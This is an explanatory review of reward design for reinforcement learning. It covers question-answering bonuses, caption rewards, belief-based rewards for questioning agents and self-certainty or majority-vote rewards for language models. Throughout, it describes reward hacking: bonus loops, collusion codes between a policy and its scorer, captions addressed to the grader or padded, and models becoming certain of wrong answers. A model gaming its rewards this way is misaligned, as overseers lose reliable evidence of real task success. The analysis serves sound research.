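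Even a perfect network would leave part of the instruction unrewarded, because the program never masks "next to", "before" or "after". Carta and colleagues acknowledge that their questions lose the order of the two subtasks. A robot told to open the grey door after moving the ball might still collect its bonuses if it did these in the wrong order. However, the network receives the whole question and may have learned something about order from its examples.

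The strongest evidence against the claim comes from their own ablation. When they removed neutralisation but kept the same pre-trained network, the robot learned faster at first and then got stuck in a local optimum, because the bonuses still influenced its final policy. Pre-training the network on successes had not been enough to prevent this, and much of the protection had come from neutralisation.

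The EAGER paper reports no adversarial search, in which someone tries to make the robot earn as much bonus as possible while failing the task. A simple version would be to train a robot on the bonuses alone and count how often it completes the instruction. The experiments show only that EAGER helped on four tasks and that PPO did not find a serious exploit in them.

### What the guarantee assumes

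Carta and colleagues also rely on a proof by Mirchandani and colleagues that neutralisation leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof compares individual episodes. From any state where the task is still solvable, the best successful episode has a higher return than any failed one, so the robot should solve the task as quickly as possible.

This assumes a sparse reward, and a policy that is certain to solve the task within some number of steps. If the best available policy sometimes fails, the robot has to weigh up probabilities and the argument breaks down. Suppose a success is worth 1, ignoring discounting. One policy heads straight for the goal, succeeds 90% of the time and collects nothing when it fails. Another takes a small detour past an object that helps the network answer a question. It succeeds 89% of the time, and each failed episode keeps a bonus of 0.1. Their expected returns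 are

0.90 × 1 = 0.900

0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.901

The worse policy has the higher return, even though the bonus of 0.1 is far below the value of a success. A bonus below about 0.09 would rank these two policies correctly. But with a bonus of 0.02, a policy that succeeds 89.9% of the time would still have a higher return than the one that succeeds 90% of the time, and there is a similar pair for any bonus above zero.

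The possible damage is limited, however. If a failed episode can keep at most b, and p is the success rate of the policy that earns the most reward in training, then the best achievable success rate is at most p + (1 − p)b. With b at 0.1 and a failure rate of 11%, the robot loses at most 1.1 percentage points. That is negligible, but the loss could be serious in a hard task with large bonuses. At λ = 2.4, four full bonuses are worth about 0.6 of a 12-step success, so by the same rough estimate a robot that fails half the time could lose up to 30 points.

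Moves in BabyAI have predictable effects, but the robot sees only the cells in front of it and does not know the layout in advance. Even with the best policy, it may search the wrong room first and run out of time. Mirchandani and colleagues call the extension to partly visible environments straightforward, and their proof adds the robot's history to the state. But the history does not reveal where an object is if the robot has yet to find it, so the proof still relies on the assumption that the robot is certain to succeed.

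Taking the bonuses back after every episode, as potential-based intrinsic motivation does, would remove the problem. EAGER's pseudocode applies neutralisation whenever an episode ends, but the text and the argument for the limit on λ restrict it to successful episodes. Anyone reusing the method has to choose between the two versions, and only the second lets the agent keep bonuses from a failed episode.

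### What if the network learns along with the robot?

EAGER needs demonstrations to train its network, but Carta and colleagues propose training it online instead, on the robot's own experience. This would change the method's safety more than any other design choice.

The robot can read the whole instruction, including the words masked from the network. If the network is frozen, the robot can earn a bonus only through behaviour the network already associates with the right word. If both are learning, they can develop a code. Suppose the robot happens to turn left twice slightly more often when the instruction contains "red". The network can learn to answer "red" after two left turns, the bonus then makes those turns more common, and each update strengthens the other. The network becomes highly accurate, and the robot collects every colour bonus without touching a ball. Laban and colleagues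 froze their networks to rule out this kind of coordination.

The network would also need reliable training labels. The program always has the masked word, so it could label every trajectory with it, but that would teach the network to answer "red" even after failures. A safer rule would label a trajectory with the word only when the environment confirms success, and with "no_answer" otherwise. But the network would then have hardly any successes to learn from early in training, which is the problem the bonuses were supposed to solve.

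ELLA is a partial compromise. Its network for recognising completed instructions stays fixed, and only the network that estimates their relevance learns online, from episodes that the environment has confirmed as successful. The robot can still distort the relevance estimates, for example by habitually visiting an irrelevant object on its way to success, but only by completing the task. This worked well for putting objects together in two rooms. But when there were over a million instructions, the robot rarely met the same one twice, and the estimates stayed noisy.

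### Rewarding answers that change

A later method asks questions about the surroundings and rewards the agent for changing the answers. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Improve the efficiency of deep reinforcement learning through semantic exploration*, trained an agent to arrange coloured balls on a simulated table. The questions follow a template, such as whether there are any cyan balls to the left of the red one, and an oracle with access to the true state answers yes or no. The reward for a step is

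r_t = Σ 1[A(s_t, q_i) ≠ A(s_{t+1}, q_i)]

which is the number of selected questions whose answer A differs before and after the action. An earlier method, *Ask & Explore* (2021), used 256 questions for every state. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the question most likely to change its answer. Over three seeds, their agent learned the task faster than one using the earlier method and one using PPO alone. Asking two questions at a time worked less well than asking one.

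This scorer makes no mistakes, since the oracle has access to every ball's position, but the reward has the same flaw as the bicycle's. An agent that pushes one ball back and forth past another changes the answer each time. Each change earns one point and the finished arrangement earns ten, so eleven changes earn more than success, ignoring discounting. EAGER avoids this loop by removing answered questions. A potential equal to the number of answers that match the goal would also avoid it, because undoing a correct placement would subtract as much reward as making it had added.

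Guo and colleagues did not report such a loop. In their experiments, the question reward fell during training, which suggests that the agent was not relying on repeated changes for reward. However, their classifier chooses questions by how likely the answer is to change, so if a loop did begin, it would keep choosing the questions that gave the agent the most reward.

### Questions as a reward for captions

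Question-answering rewards became popular again in 2025 for training models that describe images. In *CapRL* (2025), a vision-language model writes a caption for an image, and a text-only model answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. The reward is the share of correct answers. For example, mentioning that a frisbee is red earns reward if it helps the text-only model answer a question about the frisbee's colour.

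*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended this to video and took several precautions. Separate, larger models write the questions. A question is kept only if a vision model answers it correctly with the image and wrongly without it. This removes guessable questions, whereas Laban and colleagues subtracted their effect. The program also shuffles the options and averages over eight sampled questions, because the text-only model tends to choose options in certain positions. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026) applies the idea to descriptions of sound and adds a "not given" option to each question, much like EAGER's "no_answer".

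The method of Yang and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, level with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Those benchmarks work much like the reward, since in both a text-only model has to answer questions from the captions. Training with rewards from a judge model worked less well. One judge gave higher scores to short captions, and the policy ended up producing only the string ":description". Another gave higher scores to long captions, and the policy padded its output.

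Unlike EAGER's robot, which can infer its questions from the instruction, the caption writer does not know the questions in advance, so it is harder for it to tailor its captions to them. In a test with 20,000 images, using one question per image raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three raised it only to 48.5.

But a model that does not know the questions can also do well by mentioning everything. Without a reward for brevity, captions grew until the program cut off over 30% of them for length. Yang and colleagues therefore added one that stays at its maximum for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072.

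This kind of reward penalises a false statement only if it leads to a wrong answer to a question, so it favours completeness over accuracy. On one video benchmark, the trained 4-billion-parameter model covered 45.4% of the details in the reference captions, up from 33.4%, but the judge accepted only 82.3% of its statements, down from 89.4%. On another benchmark, which tests object descriptions, coverage rose from 29.9% to 54.8% and precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the fall to true details missing from the references, but acknowledge that the model also hallucinates occasionally.

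Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) found a similar trade-off in the image model when they compared the published *CapRL* model with the one it started from in *BalCapRL*. The score on a test of how well captions support question answering rose from 70.0 to 82.6. The score on a test that compares captions by overall preference fell by 16.6 points, and the average caption grew from 131 to 403 tokens.

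Their own method gives separate rewards for the share of statements that are correct and refer to something visible, the share of reference details that the caption covers, and the quality of the writing. It gained only 5.0 points on the question-answering test but 30.2 on the preference test, with captions averaging 175 tokens. *CCCaption* (2026) also rewards completeness and correctness separately. Adding a reward for correctness covers what the questions miss, but it again requires a model to judge whether each statement is true.

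### When the questions miss the point

The clearest case of a question reward going wrong involves captions for time series (sequences of measurements, such as hourly temperatures). *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the *CapRL* recipe as a baseline. A vision-language model wrote about 95,000 multiple-choice questions from line charts, and a program checked them against the underlying numbers. Only 27.9% passed this check with the model's original answer. The rest were ambiguous, unanswerable or paired with a wrong answer.

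After a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the surviving questions, the share answered correctly from its captions rose from 28.7%, barely above chance, to 61.9%. But when two other language models used the captions to pick out the described series from four similar ones, their accuracy was lower than with the untrained model's captions. It fell from 55.0% to 44.8% on one benchmark and from 75.1% to 59.9% on another.

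The questions explain the result. Of those that passed the check, 99.4% had four time intervals as the possible answers, and most were about when the series reached its highest or lowest value, so the model learned to write about times. In one example, its caption included 21 positions in time and no values. The text-only model that answered the questions was frozen, and the program had verified the answer key, but neither precaution covers the choice of questions, which the model had exploited.

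The captions were still useful in some cases. When they were the only input to a forecasting program, its errors were larger than with the untrained model's captions on two of four datasets, much smaller on one, and about the same on the fourth. A reward from a judge model led to more blatant gaming. Almost every caption (99.9%) ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader, and these paragraphs made up 43.8% of the text.

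Writing better questions is one remedy. *MVRCap* (2026) uses a hierarchy of questions about a video's narrative structure and its causes and effects to capture relations that a list of separate facts leaves out. EAGER's robot would need something similar to be rewarded for doing two subtasks in the right order.

Zhang and colleagues instead replaced all the questions with a single one: which of these four series does the caption describe? The captioning model cannot predict which details will matter, and if it describes the wrong values, the text-only model may pick a different series. Captions from a model trained this way raised accuracy on the two benchmarks to 70.9% and 88.6%.

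Even this reward depends on how hard the question is. In the main version, the wrong options had a similar average, spread and range to the right one. When Zhang and colleagues drew the wrong options at random, stating the approximate level of the series was usually enough to identify the right option. The model then earned almost the maximum reward, more than in the main version, but wrote worse captions.

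## Can an agent be rewarded for becoming more confident in the right answer?

EAGER's robot and the caption writers earned rewards when a separate network could answer questions about their work. In other tasks, the agent has to ask the questions. A support assistant, for example, must find out what is wrong before it can help. A reward for solving the problem doesn't show which questions were useful, so several methods from 2026 reward each question for the information it brings in.

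### How ΔBelief-RL rewards a question

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained language models to play Twenty Questions. The agent asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and a larger model that knows the word answers them. The method, ΔBelief-RL, rewards the agent when an answer makes it more confident in the right word. After each answer, a program reads off the probability b_t that the agent's own network gives to the secret word, given the game so far. The agent sees neither this number nor the word. The change in belief is

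ΔBelief_t = ln b_t − ln b_(t−1)

and the reward for question t is

r_t = r_end + λ max(ΔBelief_t, 0) + r_penalty

Here r_end is 2 if the agent wins the game and 0 if it loses, and it counts towards every question in the game. If an answer raises the probability from 2% to 8%, its logarithm rises by 1.39, so with λ at 0.1 this adds 0.14 to the question's reward. The penalties are 0.05 for every question, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. GRPO then compares rewards for questions at the same position, such as the fifth question, across games about the same word.

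Before reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model found the word in 13.3% of test games. Training on the outcome and the penalties raised this to 24.4%, and adding the belief reward raised it to 33.7% (an appendix gives 35.7%). DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, found the word in 14.4%.

The belief reward also helped on new tasks. Compared with outcome-only training, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate by 12.6 percentage points at guessing a person's home city, 11.1 at diagnosing customers' problems and 28.5 at solving murder mysteries with at most five suspects.

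Part of the agent's success in Twenty Questions came from a loophole in the rules. The answering model ended the game as soon as a question mentioned the secret word, so the agent learned to pack several guesses into one question. In one game it asked whether the plant was a type of fruit, "such as apple, banana, orange, or grape". Auzina and colleagues call this the optimal policy for their environment. It may explain some of the agent's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not trained on the game. However, the outcome-only agent trained under the same rule, and the belief reward still helped in the city game, where a program checked that the agent named only one city at a time.

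### Does the reward preserve the best behaviour?

Without the clipping at zero, the log-belief acts as a potential, and the belief rewards add up to its final value minus its initial value. But the final value depends on the agent's questions, so the invariance theorem does not apply unless something cancels the final value.

Suppose the log-belief starts at −9 and reaches 0 in every game the agent wins. The first strategy wins 50% of games and ends the others at −6. The second wins 45% and ends the others at −1. If the outcome counts once, λ is 0.1 and there are no penalties or discounting, the first strategy earns an average of 1.60 per game and the second earns 1.75. Setting the final potential to zero in every game would change these averages to 1.9 and 1.8, so the strategy that wins more often would earn more.

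Auzina and colleagues clipped the reward because training went worse without clipping. Large falls in belief could outweigh the reward for winning. But clipping breaks the telescoping sum, so the agent can be rewarded repeatedly for the same progress, as the circling bicycle was. If the log-belief moves from −4 to −2, back to −4 and then to −2 again, the unclipped changes are 2, −2 and 2, which add up to 2. The clipped changes are 2, 0 and 2, so the agent earns 4, before multiplying by λ, for a net rise of 2 in log-belief.

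A perfect reasoner that received only truthful answers could not exploit this reward. A true answer can rule out wrong words but never the right one, so the reasoner's belief in the secret word would never fall. A model can exploit the reward because it makes large errors when updating its beliefs. Auzina and colleagues measured changes in log-belief ranging from about −22 to 24 after a single question. A rise of 24 multiplies a probability by more than 20 billion, while a player who began with 10,000 equally likely words would need a total rise of 9.2 over the whole game to become certain.

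The penalties remove only part of the incentive. With λ at 0.1, a fall of 2 followed by a full recovery adds 0.2 to the reward, while the two extra questions subtract 0.1. Repeating a question subtracts 1, which outweighs any recovery of less than 10, but the agent could avoid that penalty by asking an irrelevant new question.

The way the algorithm assigns credit is probably a better safeguard against an agent lowering its belief in the right answer and then being rewarded for raising it again. The reward for the recovery is credited only to the next question, so training does little to reinforce the question that lowered the belief. An algorithm that credited each question with all later rewards would reinforce both questions.

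Auzina and colleagues report no such cycling. ΔBelief-RL reduced repeated questions faster and produced shorter games than outcome-only training under the same penalties. Cycling would tend to make games longer. But they do not report how often the belief fell and recovered, so small cycles could have gone unnoticed.

Training worked best with the bonus weight λ at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or more. At 0.5, a rise of 4 in log-belief earns as much as winning the game. The collapse is consistent with the bonus outweighing the reward for the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the agent was gaming the bonus.

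### What the known answer protects

The secret word is an external check because the agent cannot alter it. An agent that becomes certain of "pear" when the word is "apple" earns nothing for its certainty, since its probability for "apple" has fallen. The agent also does not know which word to signal, so it cannot develop a code with the scorer, as EAGER's robot might if its network kept learning. A program that did not know the word could still reward the agent for becoming more certain, but the agent could then earn the reward by settling on any word.

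The answer is checked, but the probability assigned to it comes from the network being trained and can rise for reasons other than evidence. For instance, mentioning pears and oranges may make the word "apple" more likely whatever the reply is. Auzina and colleagues tried to limit over-optimisation by using a copy of the network that updates more slowly as a reference. That version trained worse, but it also allowed large negative rewards, so the test does not show whether a slower reference would help with a clipped reward.

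The method also needs a known answer, which limits where it works. Many requests have several good answers, and rewarding belief in only one may make the agent's output less varied. Auzina and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated agents might one day train without external verification, but this would remove the only part of the design that ties confidence to the truth.

### Rewarding replies that change the next action

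*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bonus that doesn't require a known answer. It rewards a question when the reply changes what the agent does next. For example, an agent might ask about a user's budget, hear "$800" and search for laptops under $800. A program computes the probability of that search twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the text "No information found" in place of the reply. The reward is the difference in log-probability, averaged over the tokens of the action.

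This reward measures how much a reply influences the agent, whether or not the reply helps. The agent could raise the reward by copying the reply into its next message, because the copied words would be very unlikely without the reply. It could also ask broad questions that invite long replies.

The placeholder text gives the agent another way to game the reward. Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which measures how much the action depends on the reply. But their proof compares the action's probability with its average over all possible replies, while the program compares it with the probability after the placeholder, "No information found". If every real reply led to the same action, the mutual information would be zero, but the agent would still earn reward if that action were unlikely after the placeholder.

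To keep the bonus in check, *InfoPO* multiplies it by a gate,

g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T))

where s is the standard deviation of the task rewards in a group of attempts and T is a constant. The gate is 0.5 when all the attempts earn the same task reward and falls towards zero as their rewards diverge. On the hardest benchmark, in which agents use tools to help customers, more than three-quarters of the groups had identical task rewards early in training. The information reward was then the only thing that distinguished one attempt from another.

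Kong and colleagues looked for gaming in the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. With the gate, 58.8% of these turns were targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, and 12.4% were generic ones, such as "Could you tell me more?" Without the gate, 32.3% were targeted and 31.2% were generic, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns. The bonus therefore encouraged vague questions, and the gate prevented most of this. Because the test classified questions, it would not have detected an agent that copied replies.

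The task reward was essential. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.326 across the benchmarks before training, 0.319 after training on the information reward alone, and 0.481 after training with the full method.

### Counting what the agent has found out

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) computes the belief outside the agent. In one of its games, the agent has to find a number from 1 to 100 by asking about its properties, such as whether it is even. A program keeps a list of the numbers that fit the answers so far, and the main reward is the share of the list that the latest answer eliminates. The agent cannot raise this reward by changing its own probabilities.

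These shares do not telescope, so an agent can earn a larger total by narrowing the list slowly. Eliminating 99 of 100 candidates with one question earns 0.99, while halving the list until one number remains earns about 3.4. *ECHO* avoids most of this problem by comparing only questions asked at the same turn. Its trained model found the number in 45.3% of games, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model and 14.7% for ordinary GRPO with the same rewards. Nath and colleagues attribute GRPO's poor result to crediting every question with the total for the game. The incentive to go slowly may also have contributed, although a bonus for finishing efficiently worked against it.

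*ECHO* also reduced the share of questions that eliminated nothing, from 39.2% with GRPO to 18.6%. Nath and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way might ask real people too many questions.

The reward still relies on a language model to answer truthfully. If that model wrongly answers that the number is divisible by 7, the program eliminates 86 of the 100 candidates, including the right one. The true answer would have eliminated only 14, so an agent could in principle learn to ask questions that the answering model gets wrong. ΔBelief-RL should not reward such an error, because a false answer would normally lower the agent's belief in the right word.

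Few real tasks have a complete list of candidates. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, instead count the missing details that a question recovers. They took complete requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications, for example, became "Help me work on this article". The immediate reward for a question is

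α min(n, δ_max)

where n is the number of missing details in the simulated user's reply, α sets the size of the reward and δ_max is a cap. A second term estimates how good the final answer will be, less a charge for each further question.

Each detail counts once and irrelevant information earns no reward, so the agent cannot gain reward by losing and regaining the same knowledge. It can still gain more by asking for several details in one question, but only up to the cap, which stops a single question from dominating the comparison with the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues regard such combined questions as efficient. When they removed the immediate reward, the agent recovered fewer details per question, 0.68 instead of 0.76 on requests with an unclear aim. The agent also had little chance to discover new exploits, because it trained on a fixed pool of questions that another model had written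 in advance.

Zhang and colleagues checked for needless questions by giving the trained model complete requests. It asked a question in 5.2% of these cases, up from 1.6% before training. When the request was vague, it asked one in about 90% of cases. Prompting the original model to ask more, without training it, raised its rate on complete requests to 42.8%. Zhang and colleagues warn that developers could use such training to make assistants seek unnecessary personal information.

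Another way to prevent repeated rewards is to count only the agent's best result instead of adding up all of them. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search agent for the overlap between the passages it retrieves and the known answer, and counts only its best search. For short answers, the program checks only whether the answer appears in the passages. If the answer is "1998", an irrelevant page that mentions that year would earn the reward. A separate reward gives the agent 1 for correctly choosing to ask for clarification or decline to answer, and deducts 0.5 for a wrong choice.

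In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward whenever an observation repeats one from earlier in the episode, and give no reward for information. They argue that a strong positive reward for novelty can draw an agent towards varied but irrelevant behaviour. Under their penalty, the agent can at best avoid a loss, so it cannot build up a return by cycling or by watching a noisy television. It could still avoid the penalty by wandering through new but irrelevant places, and only the task reward discourages that.

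## What happens when a model's own certainty is the whole reward?

ΔBelief-RL rewards an agent for becoming more confident in an answer that is already known. Without a known answer, a program can still measure how certain the model is, and since 2025 several methods have used that certainty as the only reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, give two reasons for trying this. Correct answers and test programs are expensive to produce, and people may be unable to judge the work of future models that surpass them. Models trained this way often improve at first, but with longer training on many problems they tend to become certain of wrong answers.

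### How a program measures certainty

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most certainty rewards measure how concentrated these probabilities are, and do not use any confidence the model states in words. In the table, p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, y_t is the token the model wrote there, T is the length of the answer and V is the size of the vocabulary.

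| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) Σ_t Σ_v ln(V × p_t(v)) |
| Token entropy | (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) ln p_t(v) |
| Sequence probability | p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent among several attempts, otherwise 0 |

Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution. If a three-token vocabulary has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.51 and the entropy reward is −0.64. At 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, they are 1.98 and −0.11. The entropy reward cannot exceed zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps rising as the probabilities of the other tokens approach zero.

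The probability of a sequence falls with each added token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 50-token answer scores 0.005. A common variant uses the average log-probability per token, which removes this direct penalty for length.

Majority voting uses only the final answers. In *TTRL* (2025), the model attempts each question 64 times, and the program treats the most frequent answer as correct. It then trains the model on 32 of the attempts. If 30 attempts give 144 and 20 give 72, attempts ending in 144 receive a reward of 1 and those ending in 72 receive 0, even if 72 is right. *TTRL* trains on a test's questions without using its answers, which researchers call test-time training. Some systems that train a model on problems it writes itself use the same reward.

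### The early gains

Zhao and colleagues argue that language models tend to be less confident on difficult problems, and that higher confidence often goes with correctness. They replaced the usual reward in GRPO with self-certainty and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

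| Reward in training | MATH500 after 10 steps | MATH500 at the end | LiveCodeBench at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 59.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | not reported | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.8 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training with majority voting as the reward did as well on MATH500 as training on correct answers. Training on self-certainty came close, and it also improved the model's programming, which the other rewards did not. But the self-certainty model made all of its gain in mathematics in the first ten steps, while the model trained on correct answers continued to improve.

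A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 9% to 53% on MATH500. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain probably came from learning to produce a usable answer.

Direct evidence also shows that votes carry information about correctness. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH500 question from Qwen2.5-3B. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency were unreliable and caused much of the false reward.

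Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could game a self-certainty reward. When a frozen copy of the original model computed the reward, the trained model learned by about step 100 to append another, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the reward came from the model being trained, perhaps because the scorer changed during training and the trick stopped working. *The Summary Loop* had frozen its scorer to prevent collusion, but here freezing made exploitation easier. Zhao and colleagues concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents reward hacking. Later experiments, several of them with longer training, contradict that conclusion.

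### Why the reward sharpens existing preferences

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the later failures as sharpening, which means that training makes a model more certain of the answers it already preferred, right or wrong. They begin with a standard objective:

maximise E[r] − β × KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the old policy, and β sets its strength. The best new policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest. If the most common answer has probability p, its new probability is

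p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p at 0.40 and β at 1, this gives 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.60), or about 0.64. The table continues the calculation and adds a second answer that starts at 35%.

| Update | Most common answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the most common answer is right, but falls from 35% to 4% if the second most common answer is right. The average reward rises by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't show whether accuracy is rising or falling.

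A real training update moves only part of the way to this optimum. He et al. prove that the probability of the most common answer still converges to 1 under two assumptions. The most common answer must stay the same throughout training, and every update must make progress towards its optimum. The proof in their appendix requires each update to cover at least a fixed share of the distance, because ever-smaller increases could leave the probability stalled at, say, 0.7. With this requirement, the gap between the probability and 1 shrinks geometrically, but it shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update only if every update reaches its optimum.

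In the limit, the model gives the original majority answer every time, and the solutions that reach that answer keep their original probabilities relative to one another. He and colleagues tested this on four problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 attempts per step. Each problem's most common answer appeared in only 7% to 15% of attempts at the start and in 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

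Sharpening can raise a model's test score a lot without teaching it anything new. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the model's most common answer is right and has a probability of 50%. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the right answer has a probability of 20%. With one attempt per question, the model gets 38 right on average. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most common answer and gets 60 right, the same score as taking a vote among many of its answers before training.

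In practice, training can leave a model above or below this benchmark. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small mathematics model on problems from a US school competition. The trained model solved some of the problems that its original majority vote had solved, and it may also have solved new ones. It failed on others that the vote had solved, which the paper attributes to repeated reinforcement of wrong majorities.

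He et al. informally extend the argument to rewards for probability and low entropy, which are higher for responses the model already favours. The argument is harder to extend to self-certainty, because even a response the model rarely gives can score highly. They still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model, because it rewards concentrated probabilities.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

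He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained with a majority-voting reward at first matched or beat one trained on the correct answers. The reward then kept rising while accuracy fell.

One study varied four training settings for each of five certainty rewards, and nearly every combination eventually failed. Even with the most stable settings, training with majority voting collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Adding votes did not help, as the model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per question and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. A larger vote more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, which is useful only if that answer is right.

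Models failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding sequence probability produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers the score. The two rewards that average over tokens, token entropy and average log-probability, produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so raises the average. If a model assigns its tokens a typical probability of 0.8 and then adds an equal number of repeated tokens at 0.99, the typical probability rises to 0.89 without any improvement in the reasoning. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting degraded more slowly.

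He and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, but results on programming problems cast doubt on this. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four certainty rewards, all averaged over length. Its answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With rewards from test programs, they were still about 5,300 tokens long.

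The model trained with the token-entropy reward reached its best LiveCodeBench score, 16.6%, at step 30. The model trained on test programs scored 15.4% at step 100. Some of this early lead may come from answers finishing within the length limit, because training cut off responses at 8,192 tokens and the average response had been close to that length. Scores under all four certainty rewards then levelled off or fell, and the score under the self-certainty reward was down to 9.3% by step 200.

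Jin and colleagues also found that certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs, so it became less useful for telling them apart. In mathematics, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues had found that their model's certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after training. The two studies used different models, tasks and settings, and it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

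A developer might still use certainty as a warm-up before training with test programs. Jin and colleagues tried this with self-certainty. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps with test programs brought the model to 15.1%, about the same as training with test programs from the start. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, the same 40 steps brought it to only 12.0%. A short warm-up could reduce the number of test programs needed, but it didn't make the final model better.

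*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested how wrong labels affect training. Training on majority-vote labels improved the model at first, then rapidly made it worse. Masking the wrong labels kept performance stable. A model that learns from a wrong majority answer becomes more likely to produce another, and the share of correct labels was already falling before performance dropped sharply.

To see what happens within a problem, He and colleagues trained the same model on each of 25 problems separately, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer.

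### Why more problems can cause collapse

Training stability depended heavily on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model gamed the reward with 512 or more. The model did not collapse on the smallest set, even though it saw every problem 600 times, but it did collapse on the largest, where it saw each problem about once.

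The paper suggests that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was about half as large for the model trained on 32 problems as for the one trained on 512.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) objects that the theory of sharpening treats each problem in isolation, so it cannot explain why the number of problems matters or why a collapsed model may give the same answer to every problem. Ding's explanation is that the problems share the network's parameters.

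In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus to problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a particular number, a format or short answers. With three attempts per problem, majority voting pushes the log-odds by an average of

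F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves towards its current favourite. The shared parameter v receives the pushes from all the problems.

Suppose the model gives plus a probability of 0.60 on half the problems and 0.40 on the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and v doesn't change. Now suppose random variation in the samples raises v, and the probabilities become about 0.65 and 0.45. The pushes are now +0.068 and −0.025, so v rises further.

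If the model is more confident, the same nudge fades. It changes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 to about 0.92 and 0.12, and the resulting pushes are +0.062 and −0.080, so the net push is negative and v moves back. Problems with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79 amplify a shared bias, while those outside that range counteract it.

Whether the model collapses depends on which happens faster. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, so a larger set takes longer to become confident. The shared parameter collects the signal from every problem, and its growth rate does not depend on N. A larger set therefore gives a shared bias more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

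N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, F(a) is the push at the model's initial level of confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Halving λ roughly quadruples the critical number, and a more confident model can train on more problems before it collapses.

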